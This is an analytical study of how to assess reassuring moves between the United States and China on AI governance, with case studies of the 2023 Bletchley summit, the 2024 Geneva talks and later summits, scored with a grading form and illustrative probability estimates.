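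Internal assessments, such as an intelligence estimate or a leaked memo, come closest to recording what officials believed, because officials writing for colleagues have less reason to please foreigners. They rank below conduct because a belief that doesn't change behavior is of little use to the side that made the move, and because one office's opinion may never have reached the leader. Leaked documents may also be unrepresentative, since the leaker chose which ones to release. Much more of this evidence is available from the American side, because American officials testify to Congress, talk to reporters and write memoirs, while the Chinese party-state prefers to control information. An analyst who forgets this may conclude that Washington was divided and Beijing unanimous, when Chinese officials also disagreed but did so in private.

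Official readouts are even weaker evidence of how a move was received. A government writes them for its own public and third countries as well as its rival, and it would usually call a meeting constructive whether or not the other side had reassured it. But readouts do show which commitments a government is willing to accept publicly.

Commentary by well-connected experts comes last. Xiao, for example, recommends technical exchanges on safety testing and work on a way to communicate about AI incidents. These recommendations show what a scholar at a leading Beijing institute is willing to propose to an American audience, but not whether any particular American act has reassured the Chinese leadership. Commentary is most useful for the reasons it gives, which official texts usually leave out. If several experts who had dismissed an American proposal begin to defend it within a few weeks of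 each other, the official line may have changed.

### How to compare two readouts

When two governments meet, they may negotiate a joint statement, in which case both have accepted every word. More often, each publishes its own readout and can leave things out, so judging how the other side received a move involves comparing the two readouts.

1. Collect the full texts in both languages, with the time of release. News reports usually carry only the points that interested the reporter.

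2. List every substantive point and mark whether both governments report it or only one does.

3. Where both report a point, compare the verbs. If one government wrote "agreed" and the other wrote "discussed", assume only that they discussed it.

4. Where only one reports a point, ask why the other left it out. It may dispute the claim, find it embarrassing, or think it unimportant. Later statements by officials often settle the matter.

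5. Compare each text with the same government's account of the previous meeting. Governments repeat themselves a great deal, so the new phrases contain most of the information. An analysis published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, did this for the last meeting between Biden and Xi, in November 2024. The White House text largely repeated that of a year earlier, apart from the line on human control of nuclear weapons.

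6. Note where each government put the point. In the Chinese account of that meeting, the nuclear line came in the last sentence of the main body, which the Lowy Institute thought might reflect Beijing's reluctance. Placement is a weak clue, and it should not outweigh the wording.

7. Read the Chinese text against the English. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text has *chengren*, which usually means "recognise" and commits Washington to more. Tone can differ too. The Lowy Institute noticed that the Mandarin readout of November 2024 used "I" for Xi's thoughts on the relationship, which raises the possibility that officials copied parts of it from his actual remarks.

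Suppose the government in the earlier example offers at a summit to share its AI test results, and the two sides then publish the following readouts, which are invented for this example.

| Point | Sender's readout | Receiver's readout | What an analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | The two sides agreed to share them | The two sides exchanged views on sharing them | They have agreed to keep talking, at most |
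| Timing | A handover every six months | Nothing | Nobody can count on this until the handovers take place |
| Export controls | Nothing | The receiver urged the sender to lift them | The receiver wants something else and may make cooperation depend on it |
| Dangers of AI | Both countries face them | Both countries face them | They share a form of words |

The two sides' readouts together support much less than the working arrangement that the sender's readout alone would suggest, although the receiver's caution may be a bargaining position.

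### What can distort the picture

Governments often announce several things at one summit. If China relaxes a mineral control a month later, it may be responding to a chip licence, a tariff cut, a promise about Taiwan or all three. Dates help a little, since a change under way before the summit cannot be a response to it. It also helps to check whether the receiver treated third countries the same way. If Beijing relaxed the control for every buyer, the American move probably had little to do with it.

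A change of government breaks the link between a move and its reception, because the new leaders did not make the earlier promise and the rival has to judge them afresh. It can also make a statement's intended audience unclear. In November 2024, with Trump about to take office, Xi warned that trust would suffer if America said one thing and did another, according to the Chinese readout. The Lowy Institute read this both as a warning to the incoming administration and as frustration with the outgoing one. When a move is made close to a handover, its reception needs to be judged separately before and after the handover.

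Receivers also have reasons to hide that a move reassured them. Yoder points out that states can reassure each other on some issues while bargaining over others, and that a bargainer gains by seeming hard to satisfy. A Chinese government that felt less worried about American military AI might therefore keep complaining while it hoped to win concessions on chips. Domestic politics is another reason to hide reassurance because, as Xiao notes, talk of an AI race makes it hard to cooperate without appearing to concede an advantage. Praise is no more reliable than complaints, since a receiver may welcome one gesture in the hope of another.

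The other side can also respond coldly because of an unrelated dispute. According to Freeman, China cancelled arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Reading the cancellation as a judgment of American nuclear intentions would have been a mistake.

### The scoring form

Four questions apply to every US–China move on AI since 2023. The grades run from weak to strong evidence of reassurance.

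| Item | Question | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | What would a hostile sender have lost by making the move, after subtracting its gains? | Little or nothing | Enough to make it hesitate | Enough that it would probably have refused |
| Reception | How did the receiver respond? | With words only | With a costly act of its own, or with a change of mind that a reliable internal record confirms | By giving up a measure that protected it against the sender |
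| Durability | Did the sender keep to the move? | It reversed the move or let it lapse within a year | It kept to the move for more than a year | It kept to the move through a serious quarrel or a change of government |
| Rival explanations | Could a bargain, a domestic motive or an unrelated event account for the move and the response? | Yes, fully | In part | Hardly at all |

For a single act, such as attending a conference, durability refers to the policy that the act expressed. A move less than a year old and still in force gets a durability rating of "too early".

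The four grades should stay separate, because a good grade cannot make up for a bad one. If the receiver welcomed a move that required little sacrifice, the sender may simply have fooled it. A move that required a large sacrifice is still evidence about the sender even if the receiver ignored it, and other governments may learn from it.

Sadat's visit to Jerusalem scores high overall. It rates strong on cost, because his foreign minister resigned over the visit and the Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979 after the peace treaty that followed. It rates strong on reception, because Israel gave up the Sinai peninsula, which had kept Egyptian forces far from its border. It is also strong on durability, because the treaty survived Sadat's assassination in 1981. It is middling on rival explanations, because Egypt recovered the Sinai and gained American aid, and a government that wanted only those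 things might have accepted the same bargain.

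## China at the Bletchley Park summit, November 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies and universities met to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The United States and China both signed the resulting declaration.

### The invitation

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed on 19 September that Britain had invited China. LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) covered the invitation alongside the recent arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI countries.

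Several senior Conservatives opposed inviting China. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that engaging with China made Britain look weak, according to HuffPost UK. Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation. In a letter reported by The Independent, she wrote that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Japan also told Britain that it would not support inviting China, according to a Nikkei report relayed by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

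*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, published beforehand by the British research centre GovAI, set out the practical risks of inviting China. Other governments might lose enthusiasm, and people might speak less freely about some subjects with Chinese officials in the room. Side meetings for smaller groups would partly solve this, and Britain arranged one. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) defended the invitation by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

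### Two meetings on the second day

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. He spoke at the opening session, sharing a stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and his delegation took part in the rest of the first day. On the second day he did not appear in public. He missed the official handshakes and the group photograph, and British officials would not explain why, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*. A day later his ministry announced that he had still attended a ministerial meeting. When reporters asked why he had not appeared in public, the ministry referred them to the British.

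Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described two separate meetings to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including Wu. They agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, written by independent experts. Sunak chaired the other, for "like-minded" governments and AI companies, which agreed that governments should test new models for serious dangers before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties to that agreement as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, none of them Chinese.

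Clifford said there had been no disagreement with China over testing, explaining that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. He also called the tests quite intrusive and thought them suitable only for countries with shared values and a long record of security cooperation. This second reason is more relevant to trust. British ministers were ready to discuss a public scientific report with China, but they would work only with allies to test whether unreleased models could help with cyber or biological attacks.

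### What the signatories promised

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

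Almost all of these promises leave each government to decide how to carry them out. Countries would act "as appropriate" and could classify risks according to national circumstances. The text sets no policy deadlines and provides for no inspections or body to judge compliance. Such promises do not constrain a government, because it would be hard to show that it had broken them.

Signing the declaration was at least a separate decision from attending the summit. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists New Zealand among the governments present, but New Zealand did not join the declaration until October 2024. China could presumably also have attended without signing. It signed on the first day, putting its name to a statement that AI developers have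 a strong responsibility for testing dangerous models.

But signing the declaration required little change at home. Clifford, who stressed that he was no expert on Chinese law, told the committee that China's existing rules for its AI companies were much stricter than anything in the West, partly because China censors what models can say. The declaration also refers to protecting human rights. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, who pointed out that China was using advanced computer vision for domestic surveillance, which was in tension with the values in such agreements.

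### What each sender paid

Inviting China exposed Britain mainly to political criticism, and not much of it lasted. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an Institute for Government assessment, judged that Sunak had weathered the controversy. There was little risk to British technology. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said beforehand that the talks would not cover technical advances, which Britain would share only with allies, according to City AM's *UK minister*. China's attendance let Britain call the summit global. A British government with hostile intentions towards China would have wanted that too, and could have kept the testing session just as closed.

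The United States gave up even less by attending. Britain had invited China and took most of the blame for it, while Raimondo used the occasion to announce an American AI Safety Institute, as Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters. Staying away would have left Europe and China to shape the declaration without Washington. Even an American government hostile to China would therefore almost certainly have attended.

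The American appearance also came two weeks after Raimondo's department tightened its controls on sales of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese official would have had to weigh the two acts together. Suppose this official initially put the probability that the United States was benign at 0.30, and gave attendance the probabilities used earlier for an easy act. Suppose also that a benign government would have tightened the controls with probability 0.6, because it feared military uses of the chips, and a hostile one with probability 0.9. Multiplying the likelihood ratios (1.125 for attendance and 0.67 for the controls) gives 0.75, which lowers the official's probability to about 0.24. The probabilities are guesses, but the summit would outweigh the controls only if the controls were nearly uninformative.

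China's sacrifice is harder to assess. Wu accepted being left out of the photograph and the meeting where the most practical business took place. This was a small humiliation, which China limited by sending a vice minister. His government also endorsed an account of AI risk that had come mostly from Western laboratories and governments.

In exchange, China gained standing. On 18 October, a day after the new American chip controls, Xi had launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative, a short statement of principles, calls for a larger role for developing countries and for discussion within the United Nations of an international body to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains, a plain reference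 to American controls. The Chinese delegation promoted it at Bletchley, according to Yuan, writing for the Chinese industry news service JW Insights. Two weeks after the launch, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) cited the Initiative, alongside South Korean and African initiatives, as an example of international work on AI.

Wu also used the summit to air his government's complaints. He told the opening session that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, took as a reference to the chip controls. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and adapt them. China was behind the United States in AI and benefited from models that others released, so it had reason to favour open release whatever its intentions.

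Drexel suggested to Henshall that China might also gain time for its own AI development by taking part in safety discussions. He also allowed that Chinese officials might be genuinely worried about AI's dangers. A week before the summit, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-written a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI, and Drexel suspected that officials had approved it. If he was right, the paper is modest evidence that some in Beijing took the dangers seriously, but it doesn't show how they meant to treat the United States.

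Even a hostile China would probably have attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, if only because refusing would have confirmed what Truss and others said about it.

### How each side took it

The British government treated China's signature as a vindication. In the Commons debate on 9 November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan told MPs that some people had wrongly predicted that China would not come, then that it would not sign, and then that it would not agree to continue working together. She acknowledged that many members had real grievances against China. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the committee that had questioned Clifford, congratulated her on getting the United States, the EU and China to agree a text.

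Aaron Bell, a member of his committee, had asked more probing questions the day before. He thought the invitation was sensible, but asked what it would mean for the world if China remained outside model testing. Clifford replied that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as the West, though Chinese and Western standards might converge.

Chinese accounts focused on China's status and on countries outside the Western group. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the delegation had urged more representation for developing countries. Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023) quoted Wu on China's willingness to improve communication about AI safety "with all sides". On the eve of the summit, Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable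 significance* (2023) presented the invitation as proof that nobody could govern AI without China, though the Chinese observers it quoted doubted that the meeting would achieve much. None of these accounts described the West as less threatening than before.

Raimondo announced the new institute and promised a formal partnership with its British counterpart. Drexel said anyone who thought the summit was bringing the United States and China together on AI was missing the larger picture, since Washington had declared "something close to economic war on China". Robert Trager, the Oxford scholar whose work on diplomatic signals is discussed earlier, was more hopeful, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while their relations were bad. Drexel answered that American diplomats had tried to keep climate change and other common problems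 separate from the rivalry, and felt that China would not do the same.

Neither the United States nor China relaxed a protective measure because of Bletchley. The US chip controls of October 2023 stayed in force, and Washington added to them in December 2024. Two weeks after the summit, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The calm meeting at Bletchley may have made that agreement slightly easier, but the two governments were already preparing the leaders' meeting before the summit began.

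The most concrete American follow-up to the summit was with allies. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo recalled her Bletchley promise as she signed an AI agreement with Britain the following year. The Commerce and State Departments then brought together a network of AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Commission. The network, which did not include China, first met in San Francisco, as TIME reported.

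### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| Text | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | Not a party | Party |
| Seoul leaders' statement on safety science | 21 May 2024 | Not a party | Party |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 11 February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
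| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The leaders' session at Seoul was again for like-minded governments. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed to the testing plan at Bletchley. Chinese officials joined the ministers' meeting the next day, but China did not sign the ministers' statement, so it agreed to less at Seoul than it had at Bletchley.

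The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed the summit text and the United States and Britain refused. Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and his vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech and warned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The Paris text suited Chinese priorities better than the Bletchley one because it was mostly about access, sustainability and development, and covered catastrophic risk less. Chinese arguments had changed little. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* records Fu, a former vice foreign minister, defending open-source AI in Paris much as Wu had in England.

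By February 2026 both governments were willing to endorse the declaration of the New Delhi summit, which was voluntary and non-binding.

| | Britain, for inviting China | United States, for taking part alongside it | China, for attending and signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Reception | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Durability | Middling: China stayed in the summit series, though other countries took over as hosts | Middling: Washington kept signing for over a year, then refused under a new president | Middling: China refused at Seoul, then signed in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi |
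| Rival explanations | Weak: prestige and a more credible summit | Weak: influence over the text, at almost no risk | Weak: standing, and a platform against chip controls |

China's durability grade is the most debatable. China kept attending the summits through new American chip controls in December 2024 and the much larger trade dispute of 2025, which might justify a grade of strong. But it signed only the texts that suited it, and a government can easily keep up that policy through any dispute.

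## The Geneva talks on AI, May 2024

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Those talks took place once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides met alone in Geneva, which makes the meeting a better test of what each was willing to tell or give the other than Bletchley, where they were also speaking to some two dozen other governments.

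### The agreement at Woodside

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers the AI agreement in one sentence, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the talks among areas for "dialogue and cooperation", beside a working group on illegal drugs, and the item does not mention risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement modest and found the Chinese wording vaguer than the American.

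Xi complained at the same meeting that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were seriously hurting China, and he asked for tangible steps to lift them. Biden answered that the United States would keep its advanced technology from being used to undermine its security. In the Chinese account, Biden also said that the United States did not seek to contain or suppress China's development. The White House account omitted this very direct reassurance. Beijing had good reason to publish the remark, because it could quote it whenever Washington tightened a control.

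Private meetings between American and Chinese experts, known as "track two" talks, seem to have helped bring about the Geneva talks. A participant in such meetings told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI would probably not have been among the summit's results without them, because the subject is so complicated that officials first needed someone to introduce them to it.

### Six months of preparation

Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists AI among three main agreements at Woodside. The AI talks were the last to start. The two countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December, defence officials met in January, and talks on fentanyl had also begun before the AI delegations met. In late April 2024 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said in Beijing that AI talks would follow within weeks.

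American officials then tried to lower expectations. One told reporters that the meeting would produce no particular results, only an exchange of views on technical risks and a chance for each side to state its concerns. He compared it to Cold War talks with the Soviet Union on avoiding nuclear war. He would not say whether the two sides might promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa, also quotes an official as saying that the talks would not promote technical collaboration and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation".

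This last statement protected the administration from critics at home, but it also signaled to Beijing in advance that it would not get the concession it most wanted. Earlier in May, Reuters had reported preliminary American plans to restrict exports of the most advanced AI models as well as chips. Chinese officials therefore went to Geneva with reason to expect more controls.

### Two accounts of one meeting

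Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. The two delegations issued no joint statement. The White House gave its account in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese account on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs published the Chinese text with a translation.

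| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Risks of AI | The two sides exchanged perspectives on their approaches to safety and risk management | Each side presented its views and measures, and both recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks |
| International rules | The US wants to keep building global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations should be the main channel for a global framework and standards |
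| Complaint | The misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions on China, and suppression of it, in AI |
| Next step | The US affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Both sides reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco |

Both governments report that they described their own policies to each other. The Chinese statement adds that both sides recognized AI as both promising and risky, a view they had already endorsed at Bletchley. On next steps, the American statement gives only the US position, while the Chinese one only refers back to the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023. Neither statement mentions a second meeting.

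China complained of *xianzhi daya*, which the Geopolitechs translation gives as "restrictions and pressure" and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives as "restrictions and repression". "Suppression" is a closer translation of *daya*, and Chinese officials had used that word in English about the October 2022 chip controls. Geopolitechs also translates *gezi guanqie*, the phrase describing the other issues discussed, as "mutual concern". The phrase means issues that concerned each side separately, so by Beijing's own account the delegations brought different concerns.

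Neither government explained its complaint. Watson did not say what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible (Keaten and Chan 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Geopolitechs speculated that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and suggested that the remark was partly for American voters in an election year. She may also have meant military use, since officials had said beforehand that they would raise the Chinese military's growing use of AI.

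China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegates tried to get the US to reverse its technology limits and proposed joint research and development projects. American officials had ruled out both in advance. The proposal for joint research doesn't show that China meant well, because a hostile China that was behind in AI would have wanted it at least as much as a well-meaning one.

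### Diplomats or technical officials

Observers have since disagreed about what kind of delegates attended. Geopolitechs emphasized that China had sent its North America department rather than its arms control department, which negotiates on global AI governance. It concluded that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as Beijing had once used talks on climate change. It took the American choice of Chhabra and Center as a sign that Washington wanted specialists to discuss risk.

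Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the two sides sent generalists, and that neither had both people who could test an advanced model and the authority to act on the result.

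The official lists fit the second description better. Chhabra and Center made technology policy and did not test models. Neither readout mentions the AI Safety Institute that Raimondo had announced at Bletchley, although it belonged to the Commerce Department, which took part. Besides diplomats, the Chinese delegation included the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the content AI services may give the Chinese public, and the ministries responsible for science, industry and economic planning. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so it is hard to accept Brookings' description of the meeting as focused on military AI.

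Each government's choice of delegation could look bad to the other, but it was weak evidence of intentions because each also had an ordinary administrative reason. A delegation under China's North America department suggested to Americans worried about dangerous models that China would treat safety as a bargaining matter, and its protest about export controls seemed to confirm this. A Chinese official would have noticed that the lead American's job covered both technology and national security, that Washington had justified its chip controls on national security grounds, and that the Commerce Department enforced them. The administrative reasons were that the talks came out of a summit, which is a matter for the North America department, and that the White House ran American AI policy largely through the National Security Council.

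### The case that the talks cost something

China arguably gave up more than the United States by taking part. Beijing often breaks off dialogue to punish Washington, as it did with the military channels in 2022 and the arms control talks in the summer of 2024. Yet it went ahead with the Geneva talks on the same day that the Biden administration announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. In August, weeks after cancelling the arms control talks, it agreed to a second round on AI. On this view, China passed up a chance to retaliate in order to hold talks in which the Americans had refused to discuss its main grievance.

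The two sets of talks put different things at risk for China. Its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than the American one and growing quickly, so in arms control talks Beijing would have faced pressure to reveal or limit something it valued. In the AI talks, it only had to describe its policies. A hostile government would also have cancelled the arms control talks and kept the AI talks.

The case for treating the talks as a reassuring move by the United States rests on the political risk to Biden. He was running for re-election, and hawks in Congress could accuse him of helping Beijing. His officials had dealt with most of this risk in advance by ruling out concessions and promising to raise Chinese misconduct. Those precautions also removed most of what might have made the meeting reassuring.

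Either government could also have given something up by disclosing information. The Associated Press reported that American experts hoped for a glimpse of Beijing's thinking about AI, which it rarely discusses. Delegates on each side may have revealed something by what they asked about or avoided. But neither readout contains anything that its government had not already announced, and neither government reported handing over a document. Washington did not postpone any controls either. Its plans to control AI models were still preliminary in May, and American officials never presented the lack of such controls as a favour. Washington issued the next round of chip controls that December.

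### Why a hostile government would have come too

The strongest evidence comes from an American official, who told the South China Morning Post (2024) that American credibility with much of the world would rise if Washington was "seen as engaging seriously with the PRC". That gain did not depend on Chinese trust, and even an administration that meant to exploit any Chinese restraint could have had it. According to an essay for Project Syndicate, both governments wanted other countries to see them talking and were ready to offer "lip service to dialogue".

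A hostile China would also have wanted to keep relations calm while its companies looked for ways around the chip controls, and to argue against the next controls before Washington adopted them. A hostile United States would have welcomed a chance to question Chinese officials about military AI without offering anything in return. For both, refusing to attend after their presidents had publicly agreed to the talks would have done more damage than attending. The meeting is therefore close to the easy act in the earlier table, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

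### What each side made of it

Chinese commentators were polite about the meeting but scornful of American motives. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), some scholars welcomed the talks as a way to reduce misunderstanding. Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thought the briefing by American officials showed that hardliners in Washington would not change their attitude. Geopolitechs called the talks "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but counted a calm discussion as a success in itself and expected a second round.

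He also drew on his own meetings with experts from both countries to explain why the two sides might have learned so little from each other. Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, especially the risk that AI could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI. Some thought China already regulated it more strictly than the United States, which relied on voluntary promises by companies and an executive order that the next president might revoke. Reciting China's principles therefore didn't address the Americans' main concern, and explaining a voluntary American testing scheme did little to ease Chinese worries about chips.

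American officials were mildly positive. Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said three weeks later that Washington wanted to continue the talks, and suggested that the two governments could compare how they keep advanced AI systems in line with human values. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher, wrote in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that expectations had been low and that the meeting's value was the precedent it set. He said export controls were most likely to disrupt later rounds, and warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks.

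None of this amounts to a change in conduct. Washington went on planning chip controls, and Beijing kept its licences for gallium and germanium.

### The two United Nations resolutions

The nearest thing to a reciprocal act was at the UN General Assembly in New York, where each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI. On 21 March 2024, two months before Geneva, the Assembly adopted without a vote its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. The text promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, a phrase Watson used again in her statement on Geneva. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

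Co-sponsoring a resolution goes slightly further than voting for it, since a government puts its name to a rival's text and gives it some prestige. The United States arguably gave up more by co-sponsoring than China did, because the Chinese resolution calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which is close to the language Beijing uses against chip controls. A Chinese diplomat can now point out that Washington endorsed it.

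General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the United States kept restricting chips without any sign that its signature got in the way. Both governments also wanted the support of developing countries, and opposing a popular text on development would have hurt their standing there. The two signatures may well have been one diplomatic exchange, in which case they count as a single piece of evidence. Either way, a hostile government would also have signed, because signing did not restrict it and refusing would have looked petty to developing countries.

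### The second round that never came

After Sullivan visited Beijing in late August 2024, the two governments again gave different accounts of plans for a second round of AI talks, and this time China claimed more. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reports that the two sides agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) reports that they discussed progress and next steps on AI safety and risk, but does not mention a second round. Sullivan then told reporters that the two governments were working towards one, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). Yang Tao, who had led the Chinese side in Geneva, said the same evening that the round would take place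 "in due course", as CGTN (2024) reported.

When a reporter asked Sullivan what he hoped to achieve with China before Biden left office in January, he mentioned illegal drugs and military contacts but not AI. The Chinese readout had listed the AI talks in the same sentence as a video call between regional military commanders, as arrangements both sides had agreed to. The commanders held their call in September, but the AI delegations did not meet again under Biden.

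Meanwhile, unofficial talks continued. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024) records a video meeting on 7 August. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador in Washington, took part. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the American group.

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in place of a second round of talks. Sullivan presented it as a product of the AI work the two leaders had begun at Woodside. Asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would continue it, he said, "No, obviously not" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

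The reasons for the failure are mostly inferred. The Asia Society analysis attributes it to staffing, arguing that a channel run by generalist diplomats and White House staff, with no technical agency behind it, could not last through a change of president. This is plausible for the period after January 2025, when those officials left, but it explains less about the previous eight months, when they were all still in office.

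A better explanation for those months is that neither side had much to gain from a second meeting. China wanted to discuss chip controls, which the United States would not negotiate, and Chinese delegates had shown no sign of offering more than general principles on safety. The American election reduced the incentive further, because from early November Beijing could expect any undertaking to last about ten weeks. But the two governments could have met in September or October if the talks had mattered greatly to either of them.

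Trump's officials did not revive the talks in 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the officials remained fairly lukewarm and focused on chips and computing power. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. The two governments did not agree to a new one until May 2026.

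### The score, and what would have raised it

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak: some exposure to critics in an election year | Weak: it passed up a chance to retaliate for new tariffs |
| Reception | Weak: polite words from Beijing and a shared signature at the UN | Weak: polite words from Washington and a shared signature at the UN |
| Durability | Weak: no second round under Biden, and little interest under Trump | Weak: it agreed to a second round but never named a date |
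| Rival explanations | Weak: credibility with other countries, and a chance to complain | Weak: calmer relations, and a chance to argue against chip controls |

China's durability grade is slightly unfair, because Beijing said publicly that it had agreed to continue the talks, while Washington was less definite. But a promise to meet at an appropriate time has no deadline, so nobody can break it.

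Small additions would have made the meeting more informative. The figures below are guesses, like those used earlier. Each row gives the chances that a benign government and a hostile one would have agreed to the meeting with that addition, and the resulting belief of a receiver who began at 0.30.

| What the delegations might have agreed | Benign sender | Hostile sender | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
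|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting as it took place | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| With a published date for a second round | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| With named contacts for AI incidents | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| With an exchange of safety test results | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.63 |

Setting a date for a second meeting commits both governments a little, because everyone can see who cancels. It offers only slight reassurance, though, because a hostile government could attend a second meeting as easily as the first.

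Named contacts would have given each side one official with a duty to answer if an AI system failed in a way that looked like an attack. Silence after an incident would then have been a breach, so a government that wanted to keep its rival guessing would have given something up. An article in China-US Focus doubted that an AI hotline was worth much, given how earlier crisis lines between the two countries had performed. This is one reason to rate the contacts well below test results.

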